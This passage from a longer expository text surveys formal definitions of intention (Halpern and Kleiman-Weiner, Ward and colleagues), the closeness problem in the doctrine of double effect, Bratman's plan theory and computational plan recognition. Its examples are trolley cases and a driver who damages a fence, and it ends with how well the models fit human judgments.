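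Suppose there is no noise, with five strangers on the main track and one on the side track. Out of 1,000 invented agents, about 855 throw the switch. About 43 of these want the person on the side track dead, so the probability that an agent who throws the switch intends the death is 5%. If one stranger is on the main track and five are on the side track, only about 145 agents throw the switch, and all of them want the five dead. With noise, some well-meaning agents would throw the switch too, and the observer would be less certain. The computer discards the agents who don't throw the switch, about 855 out of 1,000 in the second case, and it discards a larger share as the observed action becomes rarer.

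### When either motive would have been enough

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, gives a counterexample to the simple counterfactual test. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. In the first version, Rufus's death is worth 100 units to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it if it could not affect Sibella, so the test correctly finds that he intended to kill only Rufus.

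In the second version, each death is worth 50 units to Louis. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were safe, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. According to the simple test, he intended neither death.

The same thing happens with the hostile driver's first trip. Either saving 2 units or the pleasure of breaking the fence would have been enough to send him down the lane, so he can truthfully say that he would have gone that way even if the fence had been safe.

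The repair is to test outcomes together as well as one at a time. The 2015 definition can already do this, because it removes sets of nodes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work instead with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. Rather than removing a variable, they fix it at the value the action would have given it. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is part (or all) of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

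- EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed at the values that a would give it), where the maximum is over the alternatives a′ in a reference set REF(a)
- no smaller part of O′ meets the first condition

In other words, O′ is what someone would have to guarantee the agent before an alternative became just as attractive. Applied to the first trip, with the road worth 0 and everything calculated from each driver's own beliefs, this gives:

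| Driver | Value of lane | Road, with the 2 units saved anyway | Road, with the fence as the lane would leave it | Road, with both | Intends to affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | time and fence |
| Indifferent | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | time |
| Unaware | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | time |

The hostile driver would be content with the road only if he were sure of both benefits, so he intends both. Similarly, Louis intends both deaths. And if the person on the trolley's side track were about to blow up ten other people, an agent who threw the switch would intend both to kill that person and to save the five.

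The definition answers whether the hostile driver broke the fence on purpose or considered the damage a bonus, but its answer may be harsh. Suppose the damage was worth only 0.01 units to him. The lane would be worth 2.01. Even with the time saving guaranteed, the road would be worth only 2, so he would still prefer the lane and count as intending the damage. The definition treats any welcome damage he foresees as intended, unless the lane has some other small drawback that outweighs the pleasure. Many people would say he can be glad of the damage without having acted for its sake.

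An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, under which an agent intends a particular outcome if it intended to affect the relevant variable, thought the outcome possible, and expected no other possible outcome to be better. They admit that this stretches the word "intend" when success is unlikely. Under the definition, a person who buys a lottery ticket can intend to win $5,000,000, though it would be more natural to say that they hope to win.

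They also define an intended action, as opposed to an intended outcome. An action is intended if the agent had at least one alternative and expected none to be better. Suppose a driver knows about the fence and would count its loss as 5 units, but his foot slips and the truck lurches into the lane. The lane is worth −3 to him, so he did not intend to take it.

A hostile driver whose foot slips is harder to classify, because the lane is also his best option. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar case, in which a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the climber had no alternative at that moment, so the action was not intended. This gives the right answer only if the modeler already knows that letting go was an accident.

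The definition also assumes that agents always choose what they think is best, whereas most inverse planners assume only that better actions are more likely. On the second trip, the lane is worth −3 to the indifferent driver. If he takes it anyway, out of carelessness or habit, the definition implies that he did not intend to drive down the lane. A learner that combined noisy-rational choice with this definition would treat many bad decisions as accidents.

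### Compared with what?

The definition compares an action with the alternatives in the reference set, so the choice of alternatives can change the result. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included everything else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this can fail with the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics at 1 unit each. One program would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each program costs 1 unit to run. Daniel picks the first, which has a net value of 8 units, over the second, which has a net value of 6.

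If someone guaranteed Daniel the 5 schools, the second program would be worth 9 units and he would switch to it, but a guarantee of the 4 clinics would not make him switch. So if the reference set includes the second program, he counts as intending to support only schools, which seems wrong. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he counts as intending to support both, because neither guarantee alone would be worth as much as the program he chose.

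A similar problem arises with the drivers. Suppose getting home is worth 10 units, and the time and fuel for the trip subtract 1 unit by the lane and 3 by the road. A mildly hostile driver would get 0.5 units of pleasure from breaking the fence, so the lane is worth 9.5 to him. If the observer compares the lane with the road, the driver intends the damage, because even if the road took no more time and fuel than the lane, it would be worth only 9 to him unless the fence were broken too. If the observer compares the lane with not making the trip, he intends only to get home, because a guarantee of being home without driving would be worth 10, more than the lane. Whether he breached the rule "never crush a fence on purpose" therefore depends on which alternative the observer compares the lane with.

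Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing or doing what people expect, and in some cases also with the choice that society considers moral. Suppose someone can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving the two would ruin a pair of new shoes. Each life is worth 10 units to this person and the shoes are worth 10.5, so the person saves George. If we compare this choice only with doing nothing, the person's only intention is to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, we find that the person intended to protect the shoes as well.

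This creates a circle for a learner, who needs the driver's intention to work out the village's norm but may need the norm to decide which alternative to compare the lane with. If everyone in the village takes the road, the road is the obvious comparison, but a newcomer doesn't yet know what everyone does. It would be safer to calculate the intention under several reference sets and see whether the verdict changes.

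### Outcomes the agent could not influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues' *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) identifies a different fault, which lies in the step from intending to affect something to intending a particular outcome. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when a user watches. Each user prefers either comedy or drama. The algorithm can show a video of either kind, or an addictive one that anyone will watch. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm a high reward whichever video is playing.

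Suppose a video app's users are awake 80% of the time, when watching earns 1 unit, and asleep 20% of the time, when the running app earns 3. The app's algorithm always shows addictive videos to keep awake users watching. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. Here that outcome is a sleeping user with the app on, so the definition implies that the algorithm intends something it cannot bring about. It also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend to keep awake users watching, even though that is why it chose addictive videos.

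Ward and colleagues correct this by tying intentions to settings. A setting specifies all the chance factors outside the agent's control, such as what the user likes and whether the user falls asleep. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O is part (or all) of a set of variables Y. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings w, and the sets for the variables in O all include e.
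2. Some alternative policy π̂ would do at least as well as π if each variable in Y took, in its own settings w, the value it would have had under π. In symbols, E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the settings w].
3. No smaller set of variables or settings would be enough.

Addictive videos earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units on average. A policy of showing comedy to drama fans and drama to comedy fans would earn only 0.6, all of it from users who are asleep. Guaranteeing that users watch when they are awake would be enough to make up the difference. The third condition excludes settings where they are asleep, since a guarantee there would add nothing. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes people to watch when they are awake, but does not intentionally cause them to watch when they are asleep.

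More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. Suppose storms sometimes flatten the fence before the hostile driver gets there. He sets out with the same aim every night, but he intentionally breaks the fence only on the nights when it is still standing. This definition is useful for a norm about what people do on purpose, but a norm against trying to break fences would need a broader one.

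Whether an outcome counts as intended still depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Suppose the only alternative is to show each user what they already like, which would earn the algorithm exactly as much as addictive videos do. No outcome has to be guaranteed to make that alternative as good, so the algorithm counts as intending nothing by choosing addictive videos.

The definition also covers only what lawyers call direct intent. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A rule like the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, under which the indifferent driver commits an offence, would also hold Bob responsible for the car. A learner therefore has to record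 what the agent foresaw as well as what it intended.

### Hit or killed?

All three definitions take the variables as given, and different variables can lead to different verdicts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner demonstrate this on the loop track. Their first model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the person, the person dying, and the trolley stopping, and the hit causes both the death and the stop. If the hit were guaranteed, leaving the switch alone would be just as good as using it. If only the death were guaranteed, it would not be, because a death without a hit doesn't stop the trolley. The agent therefore intends the hit but not the death.

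Their second model merges the hit and the death into one variable. The person's death now stops the trolley, so the agent intends it. The tracks, the people and the agent's utilities are the same as before. They suggest the merged model is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the person without killing them.

Merging variables can also hide an intention. Suppose a student studies for an exam to get good grades, which will lead to a job, and values the grades and the job at 10 units each. The student seems to intend both. But guaranteeing good grades would also guarantee the job, so the grades alone are a minimal set and the job does not count as intended. Adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and moving the grades' 10 units to it, solves the problem. The same fix applies to a driver who hates the fence and also wants the grass behind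 it.

The driver who wants his cattle to reach the neighbor's grass could exploit this by saying that he needs only a gap in the fence. In a model with one variable for the gap and another for the damage, the damage would count as a side effect, because he would have been just as happy if the fence had opened without breaking. If the model had a single variable for the broken fence, the damage would count as intended.

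Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of a group of cavers whose large companion is stuck in the only exit while the water rises behind them. They have a stick of dynamite, and might claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this claim ridiculous, but saw that it was hard to explain where to draw the line.

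The philosopher Jonathan Bennett applied the same reasoning to a bomber who kills civilians to demoralize the enemy. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, so the plan would work just as well if they came back to life afterwards.

The formal definitions allow a modeler to split variables further. Even the hit on the loop track could become two variables, one for a heavy object blocking the trolley and another for a person being struck. The agent would then intend only the first. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers a narrow view on which an agent intends a means only under the descriptions that matter causally to the plan. He warns that the doctrine of double effect would become "limitlessly permissive" if it relied on this view. A counterfactual test with finely divided variables comes close to that view.

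### Replies to the problem of closeness

A rule that people intend whatever their chosen means makes certain would wrongly count the death on the ordinary side track as intended, since the agent may be sure that it will happen. Restricting the rule to what the means logically entails doesn't work either. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, reports that researchers in the field have long considered such a principle too strong, and explains that a person can know an action entails some consequence without intending it. In other cases the principle is too weak. Crushing a skull doesn't logically entail serious injury, yet nobody would accept that a person intended the crushing but not the injury (Fitzpatrick, 2006, *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*).

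Fitzpatrick proposes that a harm is too close to the means to count as a side effect when the means constitutes the harm and doesn't merely cause it. Turning the trolley causes a death further down the side track, but the turning and the death are distinct states of affairs. The explosion in the cave doesn't cause the man's death in the same way, because his death consists in being blown to pieces. Anyone who knows this and aims to blow him to pieces also aims at his death.

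He also denies that counterfactuals can show that a harm was not intended as a means. If the bomber would have been satisfied with a miracle that left the civilians merely unconscious, this shows only that their deaths were not his ultimate goal. The bomber still planned to make them seem dead by killing them. An influence diagram can represent this with an arrow from "dead" to "seem dead", so that removing the deaths would ruin the plan. The bomber could reply that the bomb's impact causes the deaths and the appearance of death separately, and that he needs only the impact. This reply raises the question of closeness, which a better diagram alone can't settle.

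Fitzpatrick's proposal would have a modeler use separate variables for two states of affairs only if one causes the other. The driver could then no longer separate the gap from the damage, since flattening the fence is one way of damaging it. If the neighbor's sheep escaped through the gap the next day, that would still be a side effect. On the loop track, if the trolley crushes the person to death on impact, the agent would intend the death.

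Someone might cut an attacker to escape, knowing that the wound will prove fatal a day later. Fitzpatrick treats this as a harder case for the rule than the cave, because the injury and the death happen at different times. He also makes an exception for conventions. If a university withdraws financial aid from any student with an F, getting an F constitutes losing the aid. But a teacher who dislikes the policy can give a deserved F without intending the loss, because other people made the policy.

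Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the question by changing what the doctrine prohibits. He asks whether the agent meant to involve the victim in something that served the agent's purpose and led to the harm, which he calls direct agency. The agent need not have intended the harm itself. The cavers meet this test because they meant to blast their companion out of the way, even if they say they didn't intend his death. The agent in the loop track case also meets it, because the agent needs the trolley to hit the person, whether or not the model has a separate variable for dying. This makes Quinn's test easier to implement than Fitzpatrick's. A program would look for an intended event that involves the victim and trace the causal arrows from that event to the harm.

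But Quinn's test counts too many cases as direct agency. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack wants to ask Mary out at the library without Sam watching. He sends Sam to a coffeehouse by lying about music there, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. The test counts this as direct agency because Jack involved Sam for his own purposes and Sam died as a result. Requiring the agent to foresee the harm would exclude this case, and a model that records what agents foresee could easily add that condition. But the condition would not exclude the soldier in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article who throws himself on a grenade to shield others. He foresees his death and deliberately uses his own body, so he is as directly involved as the victim on the loop track. Quinn can reply that direct agency is only harder to justify, not always wrong, but his test still fails to class the soldier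 as merely foreseeing his death.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) argues that they have exaggerated it and that the doctrine doesn't need a criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that nobody has solved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia also finds that no clear solution has emerged. A learner faces a more practical problem, because any program that infers intentions has to use some set of variables.

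*What have I done?* argues that what people intend depends on the ordinary, shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. This reply may suit a learner better than a general criterion would. On this view, a newcomer would have to learn from the villagers whether making a gap in a fence and breaking it are one act or two. The best evidence would come from drivers who say they wanted only a gap. If the neighbors scold them anyway, the villagers may regard the gap and the damage as the same thing, or they may separate the two and also forbid damage a driver merely foresees.

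## Recovering the plan behind a sequence of actions

Suppose a farm track leaves the lane just before the fence and leads around it. A driver who enters the lane to take the track does no harm, while one who means to carry straight on is already on his way to breaking the fence. Both make the same turn into the lane, and neither has broken anything yet, so the observer has to infer the whole plan from its first steps.

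### A switch that needs a second switch

Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors invented a trolley case called the side-side track to isolate this problem. A trolley is heading for one person. Throwing a switch would send it onto a side track toward five people, but a second switch further along can divert it onto an empty track before it reaches them. Taken alone, throwing the first switch endangers five people to save one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people will still find it permissible if the agent intends to throw the second switch as well.

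The influence diagram for this case has two decisions, and the optimal policy covers both. Throwing a switch slightly lowers the agent's utility, so we can use the model to infer the purpose of each throw. The agent would not throw the first switch if the person weren't on the main track, or the second if the five weren't there. The agent therefore intends to save all six people, and that intention includes the second throw before it happens.

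Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, tried the case on 198 people and made the plan risky. There were two or five people on the side track, and the chance that the second switch was broken was 0%, 40%, 90% or 100%. With five people and a 40% chance of failure, throwing both switches costs two lives on average, against one for doing nothing. An agent who throws the first switch anyway may want the five dead, or may prefer a gamble that could save everyone. The model allows for gamblers by transforming the utility u of each outcome:

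U(u) = (1 − exp(−r × u)) / r

The agent is cautious when r is positive and seeks risk when r is negative. Suppose each death counts as −1 and r = −1. One certain death then has a utility of −0.63, and a 40% chance of five deaths has an expected utility of −0.40, so a well-meaning agent would take the gamble and throw the switch. If the chance of five deaths were 90%, the expected utility would be −0.89, and the same agent would leave the switch alone.

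The more deaths participants could expect from throwing the first switch, the less permissible they found it, and they inferred that agents who threw it liked taking risks. Participants who thought the agent didn't intend to kill also expected the agent to throw the second switch. Participants usually judged inaction more leniently, but not when the second switch was certain to work and the agent could have saved everyone. The model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.96.

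The participants never learned what the agent did at the second switch, but an observer in the village can often wait to see whether the driver turns off onto the farm track.

### Intentions as parts of plans

The side-side track draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. People decide in advance on something they will do later and fill in the details as they go. Someone who has decided to drive home tonight may not have chosen a route, but the decision already affects what else they can sensibly arrange. Desires don't commit people in this way. Kleiman-Weiner retells Bratman's example of a person who can want a milkshake and also want to diet, but can't coherently intend to do both.

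Bratman expands on the example of the two bombers from the doctrine of double effect. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorize the enemy population by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about their deaths and decided that the military gain outweighs them.

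Both pilots knowingly drop bombs that kill the children, so what does it mean to say that only Terror Bomber intends the deaths? Bratman's answer is that an intention does three jobs, which Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, later expressed in formal logic. It sets the agent problems about how to achieve the intended result, it rules out options that conflict with that result, and it makes the agent keep track of success and try again after a failure. Each job leaves signs that an observer might see:

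- **Solving problems.** Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full. Strategic Bomber needs to know about the plant, and his mission would go just as well on a school holiday.
- **Ruling out options.** Bratman imagines that Terror Bomber is considering a useful troop movement, then realizes that it would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. This counts against the movement, because it would ruin his plan. Strategic Bomber has no such reason to reject it.
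- **Trying again.** If the children survive the raid, Terror Bomber has a reason to go back. Strategic Bomber can go home as long as the plant is destroyed.

Bratman doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children *intentionally*. In his view, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A learner who hears villagers say "on purpose" therefore still has to find out whether they mean that the act was intended or only that it was done intentionally.

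In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the story leaves too much unspecified. Bratman grants that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. The signs therefore reveal an agent's plan, but not everything the agent would have been willing to do. Di Nucci also asks where the difference in the pilots' intentions would come from if both had the same goal and both believed that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy.

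This is a difficulty for the models in the previous section, which calculate an intention from beliefs and utilities and so would assign both pilots the same one. Bratman can reply that the pilots settled on different plans, much as two people with the same tastes can pick different dishes from a menu. If he is right, a learner can't always calculate intentions from beliefs and desires, and needs to watch how the agent carries out its plan.

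### The same signs at the fence

Checking whether an agent follows through may also help with the driver who saves time by taking the lane and is pleased about the damage. The formal definitions count almost any welcome damage as intended, but Bratman's signs of intention are stricter.

A driver who plans to break the fence has to work out how. He might bolt a steel bar to the front of his truck or find out which post is rotten. A driver who would merely be pleased if the fence broke does nothing extra to break it. An indifferent driver may also prepare, for example by covering his headlights, but this protects his truck and doesn't help break the fence. The observer should therefore ask whether the preparation makes the damage more likely.

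Suppose the neighbor offers to take the fence down for an afternoon so that trucks can get through. The indifferent driver slightly prefers the fence intact and has every reason to accept. A driver who wants to wreck the fence might refuse, or wait until it is back up, because the offer would ruin his plan. But people turn down favors for many reasons, including pride, and this kind of conflict may be rare.

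Retrying is easier to see. Suppose the truck's first hit leaves the fence leaning but still standing, and reversing and hitting it again takes 1 unit of time. With the same utilities as before and β = 1, another attempt is worth 1 to the hostile driver, −2 to the indifferent driver, and −6 to the driver who has just discovered the fence.

| Driver | Probability after taking the lane | P(hits it again) | Posterior after one retry | Posterior after two |
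|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Indifferent | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Unaware at first | 0.63 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

If he drives on instead, the probability that he is hostile falls to 2%. That may be too low if he had a reason to give up. Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it is achieved, turns out to be impossible, or no longer matters. A hostile driver who sees that the posts are set in concrete may drive on because he thinks he can't succeed.

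Kleiman-Weiner gives a computational reason to expect retries. When something goes wrong, an agent that keeps a record of the intended state can look for a way back to it without having to plan from scratch.

A retry shows what the driver intends when he reverses, which may not be what he intended when he entered the lane. He might have been driving home, enjoyed the first hit, and only then decided to reverse and hit again. The steel bar would be better evidence of his intention in the first hit, because he fitted it beforehand.

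### Working backward to a plan

In artificial intelligence, plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal and plan from some of its actions. Early systems mostly relied on a plan library, a list of ready-made plans for each goal. Charniak and Goldman's *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition* (1993) describes a system that retrieves the plans that could explain the observed actions, combines them in a probabilistic network, and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule.

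*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a planner. Someone still has to describe the available actions and list the possible goals, but the planner works out how an agent would pursue each goal. This version accepted a goal only if an optimal plan for it contained the observed actions, so one wasted step could eliminate the true goal.

Their next paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), gives every goal a probability. For each goal G, the program runs an ordinary planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes all the observed actions O in the right order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference:

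Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

A goal explains the actions well if achieving it without them would have cost the agent more. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

In the paper's main example, an agent moves across a grid toward one of six goals, on a path that isn't optimal for any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. After six steps, the observed path adds 3.17 units to the cost of reaching goal A but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. The program rates A, B and C most likely at the start, C and D after seven steps, and only the true goal, E, after eleven.

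The method also applies to the driver who may want to graze his cattle on the neighbor's grass. Suppose loading the cattle costs 3 units, taking the lane costs 1, taking the road home costs 3, and lowering the tailgate costs 1. The only other way to get the cattle to the grass is to walk them there, which costs 8. The observer starts with a 5% probability that the driver's goal is grazing and 95% that he is just going home.

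| Observed actions | Δ if going home | Δ if grazing | P(grazing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the lane | −2 | −3 | 5% |
| Loads cattle, takes the lane | 3 | −3 | 51% |
| Loads cattle, takes the lane, lowers the tailgate by the broken fence | 4 | −3 | 74% |

Taking the lane makes sense under either goal, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. The loading and unloading would be wasted effort for someone who was just going home, so they are evidence for the other goal.

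Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. When the program used an optimal planner and was given half the agent's actions, the true goal was always among those it ranked highest. When it was given only 10% of the actions in a task that involved spelling words with blocks, an average of six out of 20 goals tied for first place. A much faster planner that produced rough solutions was often nearly as accurate, but in the block task it found the true goal only about half the time, even when given half the actions.

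The formula simplifies the calculation by comparing only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of about 25%, but the program gives them 50%. Like the maze models, the formula also assumes that the agent knows everything about the starting situation, so a learner would have to combine it with a model of false beliefs to account for the unaware driver.

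### Sorting effects into ends, means and side effects

A recovered plan shows both the agent's goal and how the actions lead to it. In automated planning, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects. A program can work backward from the goal to the actions that achieve it, then to the earlier effects that made those actions possible, and so on to the agent's first action. Harm is an end if it is part of the goal, a means if a later step depends on it, and a side effect if the agent expected it from the plan but it is neither an end nor a means.

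| | Going home | Grazing cattle |
|---|---|---|
| End | Being home | Cattle on the neighbor's grass |
| Means | Driving down the lane | Driving down the lane, breaking the fence |
| Expected side effect | Breaking the fence | Frightening the neighbor's sheep |

The legal scholar John Mikhail draws this structure as an act tree in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007). The trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement up through the means to the end, and the side effects branch off it. Mikhail proposes that observers presume good intentions unless they have evidence otherwise, so they put the good effect at the top of the trunk. Plan recognition can replace this presumption with a probability. After the driver lowers the tailgate, there is a 74% chance that breaking the fence was a means and a 26% chance that it was a side effect.

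As with influence diagrams, the program's classification depends on the model's level of detail. If the model goes straight from "drives down the lane" to "cattle on the grass", the broken fence is not on the trunk, so the program will class it as a side effect.

### Abandoned plans and mixed goals

Most plan recognizers assume that an agent pursues one goal from start to finish. Suppose the driver loads his cattle, heads for the fence, then changes his mind and takes them home. No single goal explains the trip well. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes landmarks, which are actions that every plan for reaching a goal must include. Unloading the cattle by the grass is a landmark for grazing. If it never happens, the observer knows that the driver didn't carry out a plan to graze them, but not whether he gave it up or never had it.

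Baker's maze model allows an agent to switch goals, so it could be extended to cover agents who change their minds. The learner would then need to record the agent's intentions at each moment. On the side-side track, an agent might throw the first switch meaning to throw the second, then panic and let the five die. The learner should judge the first throw by the intention the agent had at the time, even though the agent later failed to act on it.

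People also pursue several goals at once, like the driver who wants to get home and break the fence on the way. A program can treat every combination as a separate goal, but ten possible goals make 1,023 combinations. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in a simulated kitchen where five starters, 30 main courses and five desserts make more than 1,000 possible meals. Many of the meals begin with the same steps.

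The method represents a goal as a tree of tasks. For example, "make soup" breaks down into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. The model assumes that the agent chooses a way to break down each task, is more likely to choose ways that take less effort, and then carries out the steps in any order that works. The observer may see only some of these steps. For each goal, the program compares the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall. A goal becomes less likely if the agent would have had to depart from its best plan to produce the observed actions.

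After seeing the first 40% of the actions, the new method's top guess was right 44% of the time, against 33% for the earlier hierarchical method, which gives no probabilities. After 80% of the actions, the new method was right 80% of the time and the earlier one 92%, but the new method's top three guesses included the true meal 96% of the time. For a learner trying to judge intent early, a short list with probabilities is probably more useful than a single guess.

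The earlier method also rejected a goal if the agent did anything unrelated to it, such as picking up a plate while making soup. The new model in principle only lowers the goal's probability, but this requires a planner that can insert unrelated actions into a plan, and existing planners can do so only with restrictions. The program could therefore still get a driver's goal wrong if he stops to answer his phone.

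### Goals nobody listed

A program that uses a plan library can recognize only the plans in that library. With a planner, nobody has to write out the plans, but the program still needs a list of goals. If the list contains only destinations, the program can never infer that the driver meant to break the fence, however often he reverses into it. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* also starts from a finite list of goals, and assumes that the observed actions are accurate.

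*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a more open-ended approach for robots that learn by imitation, represents an intention as a short computer program, which can include subgoals, an order for the steps and physical constraints. It tests a candidate program by checking whether an imperfect planner following it would have moved as the demonstrator did. Such a program could express "knock the fence down, then let the cattle through" without anyone having listed it as a goal. But in a richer language, many programs can fit the same few actions.

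A robot can sometimes ask a person what they are trying to do. The system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) keeps probabilities over an open-ended set of goals and asks a clarifying question when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. Asking makes sense when a person wants the robot's help, but less so with a driver who has a reason to lie.

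### Plans that are easy to predict

Even a perfect plan recognizer could mislead someone learning a norm, because the people who enforce the norm don't recognize plans perfectly. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) describes a robot that collects parts to make a key for either an orange or a green door. Its route would be inefficient for the orange key, so a full inverse planner infers that its goal is the green one, but people often say orange. Nakahashi and Yamada argue that observers can't evaluate every possible plan and concentrate on the few that are easy to predict from what they have seen.

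The researchers tested this on 47 adults in Japan, who watched an agent collect parts and judged what it was trying to make. A model with a bias toward predictable plans correlated at 0.92 with the participants' average judgments, against 0.77 for full inverse planning. They had chosen tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the gap may be smaller in everyday cases. Full inverse planning did worst when the agent still had several kinds of part to collect, and so had many possible ways to finish. It still fit a few participants better than the biased model did.

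The newcomer in the village therefore has to work out both what the driver was doing and what the neighbors think he was doing. Suppose a driver has lost a wheel nut and drives past the leaning fence three times to look for it, accidentally knocking the fence each time. Neighbors who infer the more predictable plan, that he meant to hit the fence, will scold him for attacking it. A newcomer who correctly infers that he was looking for the nut, and assumes the neighbors know this, would take the scolding as evidence that the village punishes accidents.

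## How well the models match human judgments of intent

A newcomer who learns norms from the neighbors' scolding needs to predict which damage the neighbors will think was deliberate. A model that judged intent the way people do would help with this, even when people are wrong. In tests, the models match human judgments well on whether an agent wanted to do harm. The tests provide much less evidence on whether the models distinguish intended harm from foreseen side effects as people do.

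### Strangers and brothers on the tracks

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their influence-diagram model against the judgments of 100 people recruited online. Participants read stories in which a man named Hank throws a railway switch, saving whoever is on the main track and killing whoever is on the side track. Each track holds one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. The researchers used all eleven combinations in which at least one track holds a single person.

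Participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to judge whether Hank probably thought all lives should count equally or only loved ones should count.

Participants found the act more permissible the more lives it saved and the fewer people it killed. Killing Hank's brother seemed worse than killing a stranger, and saving the brother seemed worse the more strangers died as a result. Participants were most likely to think Hank intended to kill when throwing the switch saved no lives on balance or when his brother died. But in all eleven cases, they were more likely to say that he acted to save than that he acted to kill. They inferred that Hank put loved ones first when he saved his brother,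 and that he valued all lives equally when he sacrificed him.

The model first infers how likely it is that Hank intended harm, and then turns this into a prediction about permissibility:

permissibility = 0.8 × S(7 × (0.3 − P(harm intended))) + 0.2 × S(0.3 × net lives saved)

Here S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. With five strangers on the main track, one on the side track, and no random noise in the agents' values, the probability that Hank intended the death is 5%, as calculated earlier, and the formula gives a permissibility of 0.84. With one stranger on the main track and five on the side track, the intention to kill is certain and permissibility falls to 0.05.

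The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97. It had five adjustable parameters: the weight of 0.8, two probabilities of malice, the probability that an agent puts loved ones first, and the number of strangers a brother is worth. A version with only three of these reached 0.95. The researchers also had to choose the numbers that shape the two curves, and there were only 39 average answers to match, so the high correlation is weaker evidence for the model than the same correlation on new cases would be.

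A bigger limitation is that all eleven cases had the same track layout, a simple fork. On a fork, nobody's death helps to save anyone else, so no death is a means, and agents intend a death only if they want it. A simpler model that inferred whether Hank wanted the people on the side track dead, with no definition of intention, would have made the same predictions. The experiment therefore supports the model's inferences about desires, but it can't show whether people separate means from side effects as the definition does.

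The loop track does test that distinction, because there the trolley has to hit the person to stop. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors collected no new judgments of this case, relying instead on John Mikhail's earlier finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the fork, although the same number die. The model also rates the loop as less permissible, because it counts the hit as intended. But this is a single comparison, and any theory that treats using a person as worse than harming them as a side effect would make the same prediction.

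### The presumption of good intentions

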